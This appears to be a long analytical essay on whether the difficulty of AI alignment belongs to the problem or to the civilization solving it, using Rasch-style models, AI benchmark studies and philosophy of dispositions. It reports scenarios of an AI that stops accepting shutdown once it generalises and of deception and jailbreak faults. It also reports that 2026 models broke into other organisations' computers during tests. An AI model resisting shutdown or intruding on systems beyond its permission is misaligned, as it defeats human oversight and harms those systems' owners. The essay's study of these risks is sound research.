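What developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning readable is hard to assign to either the problem's difficulty or the solver's ability. Many AI systems work through a problem in ordinary words before answering, and people can check those words for signs of bad intentions. Developers might be able to build a more capable system by letting it reason in long strings of numbers that nobody can interpret. How much a developer loses by refusing depends on how much effort people have already put into each design and on what its rivals are doing. Readable reasoning might make dath ilan's AI less capable, but it wouldn't put a developer there at a disadvantage, because nobody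 is competing. Carlsmith puts this loss in the problem profile, but he also says that safety progress, which is part of competence, makes it easier to build a given level of capability safely.

His essay contains another example, a worst case in which an algorithmic breakthrough lets everyone turn their old iPhones into a misaligned superintelligence. The minimum computing power a superintelligence needs is presumably a fact of nature, but people chose to make billions of fast phones. In a civilization that had stopped improving its chips decades earlier, the same algorithm might have almost nothing to run on.

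We can keep the split if we put conditional facts on nature's list, such as how often an AI of a certain design will scheme if people train it in a certain way. Two of Carlsmith's three examples already have roughly this form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AIs with readable reasoning go wrong 10 percent of the time and other AIs 60 percent of the time, but the readable ones take two years longer to build. These facts are the same for every civilization, so all of them face the same problem. A civilization that can spare the two years can choose the readable design and face a 10 percent risk, while one that can't will choose another design and face a 60 percent risk.

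This version of the split is consistent, but it makes the problem profile much harder to describe, because the profile has to cover every design that anyone might try, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Profiles also can't be ranked simply as easy, medium or hard, since one on which only slow, readable designs are safe is easy for a civilization that can wait and hard for one that can't.

Carlsmith acknowledges much of this, mostly in footnotes. He says there are limits to how much any "we" can control its own competence. He calls both profiles high-dimensional and warns that a strategy like focusing on interpretability might work well on one profile and badly on another. His picture of frontiers and ranges also omits how one developer's risks affect another's, and the possibility that a developer who could build an AI safely will choose an unsafe method anyway.

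The formula holds despite these caveats because it is a basic rule of probability that applies however we divide up the possibilities, as long as exactly one of them is true. Since it applies to every such division, we can't use it to decide whether a particular fact belongs to the problem or to the solver.

### Technical answers to political problems

One part of competence can also substitute for another. Nate Soares writes that, in principle, enough mastery of the technical problems "might substitute" for solving the political ones, although he expects that in practice a lot of things will have to go right. Yudkowsky's textbook is an extreme example, because whoever had it could finish before any rival was ready.

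Suppose a leading project's rivals will be able to build a dangerous AI in two years. If the project can solve alignment in six months, it doesn't need anyone's cooperation. If alignment takes five years, someone has to hold the rivals back for three years, and if it takes twenty, for eighteen. The political difficulty therefore depends on the technical difficulty. People who call alignment technically manageable but politically hopeless need to say how long they think the technical part would take.

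Restraint can also replace technical progress. A civilization that could reliably refuse to build superintelligence would never need to align one, though Carlsmith would say it had avoided the problem rather than solved it.

Soares is a pessimist who mostly blames the solver. He considers alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, like others people have mastered. Many people assume he thinks it is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, which he calls "flatly false". He thinks it is somewhat harder than those other problems because we probably have to understand general intelligence before we have spent much time working with it, but he says this alone would not destroy his hope. He has lost hope because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts.

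Soares's description of the hard parts is mostly about the problem itself. He expects that when an AI becomes able to do well in situations far outside its training, its capabilities will carry over but its alignment won't. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions, let their operators remove them from games, and answer moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one AI becomes much more generally capable and is no longer willing to accept shutdown. If Soares is right, a better civilization would also face this difficulty, but would have more people working on it. Calling such a problem "normal" may understate it, since few sciences have had to succeed before anyone could safely study their subject.

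### Ability minus difficulty

People who design exams have a similar problem. If most of a class gets a question wrong, the question may be hard or the class may be weak. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed a simple model for telling these apart:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that someone answers correctly, a is their ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p). A 75 percent chance, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50 percent. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the chance is 73 percent.

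The example below applies this to alignment, using invented numbers. The first forecaster thinks our civilization is weak and the problem is modestly difficult. The second thinks our civilization is very capable and the problem is extremely difficult. The third sets our civilization's ability at zero.

| Forecaster | Our ability | A careful civilization's ability | Difficulty of alignment | Chance that we succeed | Chance that the careful civilization succeeds |
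|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Second | 101 | 103 | 102 | 27% | 73% |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

The second forecaster has added 100 to every ability and difficulty in the first row, and the third has subtracted 1. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the chances, so all three make the same predictions. The first two forecasters might disagree about whether alignment is very hard, but no result could favor one over the other.

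The numbers are meaningful only once people agree to fix the value of one point, called an anchor. One way to do this is to set the ability of a reference actor to zero. The difficulty of alignment is then 1 if the reference actor is our civilization and −1 if it is the careful civilization.

The model does separate difficulty from ability when we compare two problems. Suppose a second problem has a difficulty of 4 on the first forecaster's scale. Our chance of solving it is 5 percent and the careful civilization's is 27 percent, so each civilization's log-odds are 2 units lower than they were for alignment. Someone who knew only how often each civilization solved each problem could therefore work out that the second problem is 2 units harder.

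To do this, though, we need several attempts at more than one problem. Nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligence, and in Yudkowsky's view we will get only one try. If it failed, any survivors couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the problem had been very hard or the civilization not very capable. We therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on AI systems to judge the problem's difficulty and the record of companies and governments to judge the solver's ability.

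In the Rasch model, making a problem harder lowers every solver's chance of success, including solvers we want to fail. *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* uses a similar idea. A misaligned superintelligence might have to delegate work to other agents, for example to control nanobots in people's brains, and would then have its own alignment problem. The author's reply to a reader sets separate limits for humans and the superintelligence on how complex an agent each can align, and both limits fall as alignment gets harder. If humans are going to fail anyway, they should hope that the problem is too hard for the superintelligence as well. This argument assumes that both solvers face much the same problem, which is doubtful. A superintelligence might be able to delegate to copies of itself, which human developers can't do.

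### More than one kind of ability

If people have only one kind of ability, any two of them will agree about which of two problems is harder. They may disagree if different problems call for different abilities.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two problems each have a difficulty of 2, but one depends entirely on technical insight and the other entirely on coordination. One civilization has 3 units of technical ability and 1 of coordination. Another has 1 unit of technical ability and 4 of coordination.

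| | Technical problem | Coordination problem |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant, quarrelsome civilization | 73% chance of success | 27% |
| United, less inventive civilization | 27% | 88% |

The first civilization finds the coordination problem harder, and the second finds the technical problem harder. Both are right, because which problem is harder depends on who is solving it. A problem profile that requires a deep new theory may be harder for a patient civilization than for an inventive one, while one that requires decades of waiting may be harder for the inventive civilization. Anyone who places alignment on a single line, as on Olah's scale, assumes that such reversals are rare or don't matter much.

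There is some evidence on how well a single line works for AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to put the capabilities of AI models and the difficulty of the tests they take on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. No model had taken all the tests, but each had taken at least four, so the researchers could compare two models that had no test in common through others that overlapped with both. Their equation is close to Rasch's:

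score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the sigmoid, which converts log-odds into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope α differs between benchmarks and controls how quickly scores rise as models improve.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. As in the Rasch model, adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, 2.65. If they had set GPT-4's capability to 0 instead, GPT-5's would be 1.05 and WinoGrande's difficulty would be −1.60, with no change to any prediction.

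They admit that a capability of about 2.6 isn't very informative on its own. One suggestion is to use the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, since many researchers have used both models. By that measure, o1-mini on its high setting is about half a jump better than GPT-4.

A single number for a model's overall capability predicts its scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation. But there are reversals of the kind described above. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Another analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, which its author called "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

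It would be rash to conclude from AI models that civilizations also differ mainly along one dimension of ability. Developers train AI models in similar ways on similar data, so it isn't surprising that a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. Carlsmith's backdrop capacity may have a comparable effect on civilizations, since wealth, education and decent institutions often go together. But the imaginary actors people compare us with have very uneven advantages. For example, the owner of the textbook is no better at politics than we are.

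Ho and colleagues also had trouble estimating the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, which they think they overestimated. The newest tests had few good scores, and when every model does badly, it is hard to tell how far out of reach a test is. For example, in Rasch's model, an AI whose ability is 5 units below a problem's difficulty has about a 0.7 percent chance of solving it, and one 8 units below has about a 0.03 percent chance. In a hundred attempts, we would probably see no successes in either case. We have even less evidence about the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence, because we don't have a hundred failed attempts to learn from.

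### Difficulty in working hours

A scale is easier to understand if its anchor is something outside the tests, and the best-known example uses human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI systems this way. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people anywhere from 1 second to 30 hours. One of the short ones was picking out a certain kind of file (3 seconds), and one of the long ones was speeding up a financial program by writing custom code for a graphics chip (8 hours). For most of the tasks, they timed skilled people and averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then had AI systems attempt the same tasks and fitted this equation:

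p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, and its logarithm serves as the difficulty. The AI's ability is the logarithm of h, its "time horizon", which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o1 model, h was about 39 minutes. Measuring in hours instead of minutes would subtract the same amount from log h and log t, so the predictions would stay the same.

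METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, from how long humans take to complete it, rather than working it out from which AIs succeed, as the Rasch model would. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises this as a common measure for comparing very different tasks. The drawback is that the scale depends on whose time METR measures.

Kwa and colleagues saw how much the solver matters when they took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six tasks. The repository's maintainers fixed all six. Outside contractors, similar to the people METR had timed for its other tasks, attempted four. Three AI models also tried them, and the maintainers scored the work from 0 (wrong) to 1 (ready to use).

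| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Average scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 14 | 0, 1 and 0.85 |
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 0.35, 0.45 and 0.875 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, with small flaws | 18.6 | 0.02, 0 and 0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, but needed changes | 5.65 | 0, 0 and 0 |

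Kwa and colleagues summarize the gap as 5 to 18 times. The bottom of that range is probably too low, because the contractor on issue 8 scored only 0.25 and would have needed longer to finish the job properly. The other three ratios are between 14 and 19.

If maintainers just had more of one general ability, we might expect the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time to be roughly the same for every task. But maintainers took four times as long on issue 8 as on issue 1, while contractors took only 1.4 times as long. This could mean that the gap in difficulty between the two issues is larger for maintainers than for contractors, but with only one contractor's time per task, it could easily be chance.

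Maintainers' times poorly predicted the AIs' performance. Three tasks took maintainers five minutes each, but the AIs did well on some and failed completely on issue 11, which only required adding simple comments to ten files. Contractors' times fit the results better, though not perfectly. Issue 1 was an 81-minute task, which o1 should usually fail with its horizon of 39 minutes, but it did very well.

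The contractors and the AIs also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the code relied on. The AIs knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. So two solvers may need different kinds of help even when a task is about equally hard for both.

A task's difficulty for AIs doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty for AIs with a version of the Rasch model and compared it with how long the task takes people. Overall, longer tasks were harder for AIs, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,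 though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the pattern will hold for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

Nobody can measure the difficulty of alignment this way, because METR's times come from people who finished the task, and nobody has finished aligning a superintelligence. The closest substitutes are guesses like Yudkowsky's, that ordinary science with unlimited retries would need a century and someone with the textbook would need six months, a 200-fold difference. A large gap of this kind seems at least possible, since knowing the code well made maintainers more than ten times faster than contractors at several tasks. But the maintainers learned from years of work on code that already existed, and nobody has had that kind of practice with a superintelligence.

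## Whether naming a hypothetical actor makes difficulty a fixed fact

In the Rasch model, difficulties have no definite values until someone chooses an anchor, and the ability of an imagined civilization could serve as one. That suggests an argument that the difficulty of alignment is a fixed fact after all:

1. Difficulty is a relation. A problem is difficult for someone, in some set of circumstances.
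2. We can put one actor, such as dath ilan, in the "someone" place and describe that actor completely.
3. Nothing we do changes the description. If OpenAI hires a thousand alignment researchers tomorrow, dath ilan has no more researchers than before.
4. So how difficult alignment is for that actor doesn't depend on anything we do.

"Soluble in water" works in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs the claim that something is soluble at a certain time with the claim that it would dissolve if someone put it into water at that time. As *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* explains, things can have properties of this kind without ever displaying them, so salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never gets wet. If every ocean dried up, salt would still be soluble in water. The fact that dath ilan is fictional is therefore no objection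 to the argument, because we can ask how such a civilization would do even though none will ever try.

The words "at that time" matter more for alignment than for salt. Suppose we ask how well dath ilan would do if it took over AI development as it stood in October 2026. By 2030 companies will have built more chips and published more algorithms, and dath ilan might do better or worse if it took over then. So the third step holds only if we specify a date for the problem as well as describing the actor.

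### Difficult for whom

Philosophers widely accept the first step. *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein 2019) reports that Gwen Bradford, in her book *Achievement* (2015), argues that no activity is difficult in itself. If climbing Mount Everest seems difficult no matter who tries it, that is only because we are tacitly thinking of human beings. However difficult an activity is for us, we can imagine an alien who would find it easy.

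Bradford and von Kriegstein disagree about what difficulty consists in. Bradford thinks an activity is difficult for someone to the degree that it takes intense effort from them. Von Kriegstein thinks there is another kind of difficulty, a low chance of success for some reference class of people, such as adults of average ability. He imagines a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree and make a bonfire of it, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. The father's task takes far more effort, but he knows how to do it and would almost certainly succeed. The mother would play no harder than usual and would probably fail.

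These two kinds of difficulty come apart for civilizations too. A fifth of dath ilan's smart people work on its secret project for generations, and Yudkowsky gives them a 97 percent chance of success. If difficulty is effort, alignment is enormously difficult for dath ilan. If it is a low chance of success, alignment is hardly difficult for dath ilan at all. People who call alignment "manageable" for a better civilization usually seem to mean that it would probably succeed, which is compatible with the work taking over a large part of its economy. (*Difficulty*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Mind*, explains difficulty as cognitive demand instead. That is harder to apply here, because a civilization has no single mind.)

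Bradford and von Kriegstein also disagree about whose difficulty counts. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's complex caprices without effort. Bradford concludes that playing them was no achievement for him. Von Kriegstein thinks it was, because most people fail at them. If he is right, alignment might still be a very difficult problem even if dath ilan could align a superintelligence easily.

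When von Kriegstein writes about what "most of us" would fail at, he can draw on billions of adults. But we know of only one civilization, so we have no average to use as the standard, and anyone who wants a reference civilization other than ours has to make it up.

### How much the description has to contain

Words like "careful", "coordinated" and "competent" can describe many different civilizations. Suppose someone would call a civilization competent if it had 10 to 40 years, ordinary or exceptional researchers, and one to three tries. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the log-odds of success on a single try be −2 with ordinary researchers and 10 years. Exceptional researchers add 1, and 40 years instead of 10 adds 2. If the tries are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³.

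| Civilization | One try | Three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers, 10 years | 12% | 32% |
| Exceptional researchers, 10 years | 27% | 61% |
| Ordinary researchers, 40 years | 50% | 88% |
| Exceptional researchers, 40 years | 73% | 98% |

All eight civilizations are competent, and their chances run from 12 to 98 percent. Each figure could be a fixed fact about one civilization, but the phrase "a competent civilization" doesn't specify which one.

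How much this vagueness matters depends on how hard the problem is. If we make alignment much harder by subtracting 8 from all the log-odds, even the best-placed civilization has only about a 0.3 percent chance of solving it with three tries. "Alignment is very hard for a competent civilization" would then be true whichever civilization we meant. The vagueness also matters little if the problem is so easy that all eight civilizations would almost certainly solve it. It matters most for problems between these extremes, and alignment must be one of them if a better civilization would solve it and we would not.

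One way to handle a vague description is to assert only what is true of every actor that fits it. Some philosophers treat words like "tall" this way and call the method supervaluation. In the table, four civilizations are more likely than not to succeed and four aren't, so we can't say that a competent civilization would probably succeed. We can say that it has at least a 12 percent chance, and that any of these civilizations would do better with more time. We can also say that competent civilizations with 40 years and three tries would probably succeed, whether their researchers were ordinary or exceptional. But each detail we add to the description excludes some of the civilizations that people meant by "competent".

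"Soluble in water" is also slightly vague. The abstract of *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa, 2006) begins with the idea that a soluble lump of sugar would dissolve in any water, anywhere, at any time. Taken literally, this would make salt insoluble, because 100 grams of water at room temperature can dissolve only about 36 grams of salt, and brine that already contains that much won't dissolve any more. The vagueness causes no trouble in practice because everyone has roughly the same glass of fresh water in mind, and chemists who need to be exact give a quantity and a temperature. People who talk about a better civilization have much more varied things in mind, from a two-year lead to generations of secret research.

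Von Kriegstein has a similar problem with his "average" adult. He leaves open how to make the idea precise and isn't sure that average adults are the right group. Advantages like wealth are especially hard to handle. A rich kid who buys an expensive car hasn't done anything difficult, even though the average person couldn't afford it. The natural fix is to ask whether average people could buy the car if they had the same money. But if we also gave them Heifetz's skill, the caprices would no longer count as difficult. So von Kriegstein distinguishes external endowments such as money, which make a task less difficult, from internal ones such as talent, which enable people to do more difficult things.

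Describing a civilization as having ten more years doesn't settle whether the extra time is a talent or a piece of luck. The textbook from the future is luck, much like the rich kid's money, but the extra decade in *AI 2040* is partly the work of the governments that negotiate and enforce the deal. If the ability to wait is a talent, a civilization that waits ten years and then aligns its AI has done something very difficult, whereas if the ten years are luck, it has faced an easier problem than ours.

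### Competence defined by success

If "competent" means "able to solve alignment", a competent civilization would solve alignment by definition. The same kind of definition would imply that a competent civilization would build a perpetual-motion machine, even though no civilization can. Few people would explicitly define competence this way, but phrases like "as much time as it needs" and "careful enough to avoid any fatal mistake" have the same effect.

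We can detect such phrases by trying them on a task we know is impossible. "A civilization with as much time as it needs could build a perpetual-motion machine" is true only in an empty sense, because no amount of time is enough. "A civilization with a thousand years could build a perpetual-motion machine" is false. The phrase "as much time as it needs" therefore guarantees success whatever the task is, while "a thousand years" describes the civilization.

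The same danger arises in work on properties like solubility. *Unfinkable dispositions* discusses the suggestion that a thing has such a property if it would respond in the right way under ideal conditions. If ideal conditions for solubility were just those in which the thing dissolves, we could call anything soluble. The paper instead defines ideal conditions as those in which the actual laws of nature hold and there is no outside interference of certain kinds, such as an antidote that stops a poison from working. We could describe a civilization in the same way, as one with no rival within ten years of it, no investors to satisfy, no spies, and researchers as clever as ours. This description doesn't mention alignment, so the civilization could still fail. If we added "and it makes no fatal errors", the description would be circular again.

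Another option is to judge a civilization's competence by its record at other things, such as developing vaccines or running nuclear reactors. This avoids circularity as long as people apply it consistently. Suppose two civilizations have equally good records, but only one is good at predicting how an unfamiliar kind of mind will behave, and only that one aligns its AI. Concluding that the other was not really competent would make success at alignment part of the definition of competence.

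Several of the imaginary actors pass this test, because the people who describe them expect them to fail some of the time. Yudkowsky expects many of his wiser worlds to die, and Kokotajlo gives his own plan a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When the answer is only a chance

A civilization might not be as predictable as salt, which dissolves every time someone stirs a pinch of it into fresh water. If we could start dath ilan a hundred times from exactly the same state, small accidents, such as which researcher read which paper, might lead it to succeed in some runs and fail in others. In that case, even a complete description of the starting state wouldn't determine whether it succeeds.

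This changes the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute the argument. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a 50 percent chance of decaying within about 12.3 years. Nothing determines in advance when a particular atom will decay, but the chance is a fixed physical fact. If difficulty is a low chance of success, as von Kriegstein thinks one kind of difficulty is, then a fixed chance is enough for the argument.

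Chance makes it harder to say what a better civilization *would* do. Leitgeb (2012) defends a theory on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when the chance of B given A is high enough. If the civilization has an 80 percent chance of aligning AI, the claim that it would succeed is true with a threshold of 75 percent and false with a threshold of 95 percent, although nothing about the civilization has changed.

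On another view, there may be no fact about whether dath ilan would succeed. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) treats a conditional belief as belief in one thing on the supposition of another, rather than belief that something is the case. She asks whether this also applies to conditionals about what would have happened. If it does, someone who is 80 percent confident that dath ilan would succeed isn't 80 percent confident in some further fact about dath ilan. So it is probably safer to talk about the civilization's chance of success than about what it would do.

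Nobody can infer this chance from forecasters' numbers, though. Suppose one forecaster thinks alignment is either easy enough that a careful civilization would be certain to succeed, or impossible, and she gives the easy case 70 percent. Another thinks he knows exactly how hard the problem is and that the outcome depends on accidents, with a 70 percent chance of success. If she is right about the two possibilities, the fixed chance is either 0 or 100 percent and she doesn't know which, whereas he thinks it is 70 percent. Experiments that settled whether alignment was possible would move her estimate to 0 or 100 percent without changing the fixed chance.

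Greenblatt's 7 percent and Kokotajlo's 15 percent presumably combine uncertainty of both sorts.

### How a careful civilization changes the problem

We may still measure the wrong thing even if we describe the actor completely and without circularity, and accept a probability instead of a definite outcome. Supposing that a careful civilization faces the problem may change the problem.

Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. He found it in the work of several well-known philosophers, including in John Rawls's definition of "good". *Dispositions and Counterfactual* (2006) gives a short example. Suppose that people ought to believe whatever ideal versions of themselves would believe. An ideal Alice would believe that she was ideal, but the actual Alice shouldn't believe that about herself.

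In *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, Southwood explains the fallacy with a more serious example from the philosopher Susan Wolf. A woman attacked on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but she is too frightened even to consider it. According to one old theory, a person is able to do something if they would succeed after choosing to do it, which means she is able to scream. But imagining her choosing to scream means imagining that she has already overcome the fear, which was the only thing stopping her.

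Some philosophers define a true claim as one that suitably informed, rational enquirers would believe. On this definition, the claim that there are no such enquirers can't be true, because if there were any, they wouldn't believe it. It seems to follow that such enquirers must exist, which is absurd. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* examines whether the definition has consequences of this sort. Talk of a better civilization carries a similar risk. Part of what makes alignment hard here may be that nobody is developing AI carefully enough, which is automatically false in any world where we imagine a careful civilization in charge.

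A careful civilization might build a different kind of AI than we would. In the version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to try to align an AI. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that it can safely act without anyone being able to stop it. The other is to build a "corrigible" AI, which doesn't share all our aims but still lets people correct it and shut it down. He thinks both are out of our reach, the first because human values are too complicated to get right on the first try, and the second because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down. He warns that people who switch between the two approaches can confuse themselves about whether alignment has to be difficult. If a careful civilization spent centuries on the first approach while a hurried one tried the second, their success rates would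 measure the difficulty of two different problems.

The ideal civilization might also wait to align AI until it had become a different civilization. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause on AI, followed by making people more intelligent, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers. The smarter people would then work out how to align AI. Our original description of the civilization's researchers would no longer fit them. The civilization would also face a new danger, because, as Carlsmith points out, people with greatly enhanced abilities might be able to take over the world, and having human motives doesn't guarantee that they wouldn't.

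Or it might never build a superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a hundred careful civilizations. Fifty of them never build one. Thirty spend longer and build a kind that people can understand, and 27 of those succeed. The other twenty build the kind our companies are working on, and eight succeed. We can then answer the question "how well do careful civilizations do?" in three ways:

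| What we count | Result |
|---|---|
| Careful civilizations that avoid disaster | 85 of 100, or 85% |
| Successes among those that build any superintelligence | 35 of 50, or 70% |
| Successes among those that build our kind | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Only the 40 percent figure is about the problem our companies face, and even that may be misleading. The twenty civilizations that chose our kind of AI may have been the least careful of the hundred, or they may have had unusually good evidence that it would be safe, so we don't know how the other eighty would have done with it.

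*Finkish Dispositions* describes the general pattern using a disc that gives Lewis a sensation of yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him or that he is disposed to respond to it, and normally the choice doesn't matter. It does matter if bringing the two together would change one of them. In a standard example, which *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* also discusses, a sorcerer will magically harden a fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, the kind of AI we are building might be extremely hard to align even if no careful civilization would ever fail to align it, because a careful civilization would change the design before trying.

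Philosophers have a repair for the fallacy, and Southwood illustrates it with a squash player called Alma. She is such a bad loser that if she tries to shake hands with an opponent who has beaten her, she will punch them. An ideally rational Alma would shake hands, but the actual Alma should instead do what the ideal Alma would want her to do, which is to go away and cool off. Southwood credits the distinction to Michael Smith, who calls the two approaches the "example" and "advice" models. Peter Railton had proposed much the same repair in 1986, in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes.

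For alignment, the equivalent is to give the careful civilization our problem rather than its own. It takes over in October 2026, with our chips, training methods and published research, and has to align the kind of AI our companies are building. *AI 2040* partly does this, because it makes America wise but leaves China, the companies and the existing chips much as they are.

The difficulty is knowing how much of our situation to hand over. Southwood warns of an opposite mistake, which he calls the concessional fallacy, in which a theory gives wrong answers because it concedes too much to how things actually are. Suppose that well-off people ought to give a certain share of their income to people in desperate need, but almost nobody does. If ideal people had to agree on a rule to follow in our circumstances, knowing that hardly anyone would give that much, they might settle for a smaller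 share. People would then have a weaker duty just because they were failing to meet the stronger one. (Southwood goes on to question whether ideal people would really agree to this.)

If we give the careful civilization our chips and algorithms, it faces our technical problem. If we also give it our rival companies, it faces a deadline too. If we add our companies' habit of cutting corners, it is no longer careful, and we are just asking how we would do ourselves. The deadline is probably the hardest part to classify, because it depends partly on how quickly hardware improves, which looks like part of the problem, and partly on companies' unwillingness to wait for one another, which looks like one of the faults the careful civilization is supposed to lack.

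We also have to forbid the civilization from changing the kind of AI or refusing to build it, which makes the question rather artificial. It is a bit like asking how well a careful driver would cope at 150 kilometres an hour on an icy road. There may be an answer, but careful drivers avoid accidents largely by not driving that fast on ice.

### Whether every actor would find the same problems harder

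Someone who believes that difficulty is a fixed fact has a good reply, which is that the level of difficulty varies from actor to actor but the order of problems from easiest to hardest stays the same. Olympic diving, for example, has an official ranking of dives by difficulty that is the same for every diver. Von Kriegstein points out that most spectators couldn't do the majority of these dives however hard they tried, but that some would still be further beyond them than others. If alignment problems have an order like this, then "aligning a superintelligence is harder than aligning a chatbot" could be true for our companies, for dath ilan and for everyone in between, and we wouldn't have to name an actor when we said it.

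For some pairs of problems we can prove that this is right. If nobody can succeed at B without also succeeding at A, then for every actor

P(success at B) ≤ P(success at A)

Some comparisons of difficulty don't depend on how we imagine the actor. Carlsmith sets two conditions for solving alignment, Safety and Benefits. Meeting both is at least as hard as meeting Safety alone, because anyone who meets both has met Safety. Succeeding with only one try is also at least as hard as succeeding with three, provided that the first try is the same in both cases and the civilization stops once it succeeds.

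In most of the comparisons people want to make, neither task is part of the other. Landing on the moon isn't part of aligning a superintelligence, or the other way round, so nothing guarantees that every actor would find the same one harder. Civilizations with different strengths can find different problems harder, as the brilliant, quarrelsome civilization and the united, less inventive one did. Von Kriegstein gives an example from basketball, where a short player may need more skill than a tall one to make a layup, a shot from right next to the basket. He treats such cases as exceptions. That may be true of athletes, who have fairly similar bodies and train in similar ways, but the imaginary civilizations have much less in common.

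A stable order of difficulty also wouldn't be enough to support the claim that alignment is hard for us and manageable for a better civilization. That claim means that we would probably fail and they would probably succeed. A civilization could have a 99, 98 and 97 percent chance of solving three problems, or a 3, 2 and 1 percent chance, and the order of difficulty would be the same. The defender can therefore say that aligning a superintelligence is harder than aligning a chatbot without naming an actor, but has to name one to call alignment "manageable".

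### What is fixed and what people choose

Difficulty for a hypothetical actor is a fixed fact only once someone specifies the actor's time, talent and number of tries, the kind of AI, the date work starts, what counts as success, and how far the actor may change the problem. After that, nothing companies or governments do later can change the actor's chance of success, and people can be wrong about what it is. But a different specification gives a different but equally fixed fact. Alignment could be easy for someone with Yudkowsky's textbook and very hard for OpenAI, so two people who made these claims wouldn't be contradicting each other.

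The choice of actor isn't necessarily arbitrary, because some actors suit a question better than others. Von Kriegstein chose average adults to explain why some achievements are greater than others, and he allows that questions about blame may need a different account of difficulty. A civilization with a century and unlimited retries is a sensible choice for asking whether human science could ever align a superintelligence, but a poor one for asking whether a particular company will do it by 2030. People go wrong when they argue that alignment is solvable for the civilization and then treat it as solvable for the company.

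The argument also works for real, imperfect actors. We could choose Anthropic as it was on 7 October 2026, with the staff, computers and rivals it had that day. The company will change, but the facts about that date won't, so the difficulty of alignment for Anthropic on that date is just as fixed as the difficulty for dath ilan. It is also easier to investigate, because Anthropic has a track record, whereas for dath ilan we have only what Yudkowsky has written.

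## What the record of actual developers and governments shows

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies published unusually detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. These accounts are some of the best evidence we have about how actual developers behave, although the companies chose what to include. They bear on all three of Carlsmith's security factors: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint.

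### Safety progress

AI systems can now do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the retrained model on several safety benchmarks at once, and repeated the process. They found methods that reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been optimizing for, in long simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

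Twenty-eight experienced human researchers worked on the same benchmarks for up to eight hours each and did worse than the AI agents. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the safety gap and the humans closed 20 percent. But the agents could test and improve their methods, while the humans had to submit a method without seeing how it performed. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of retries, one of the advantages Yudkowsky gives his imaginary scientists. The agents also did no better when they started from the humans' ideas, which is a more telling result.

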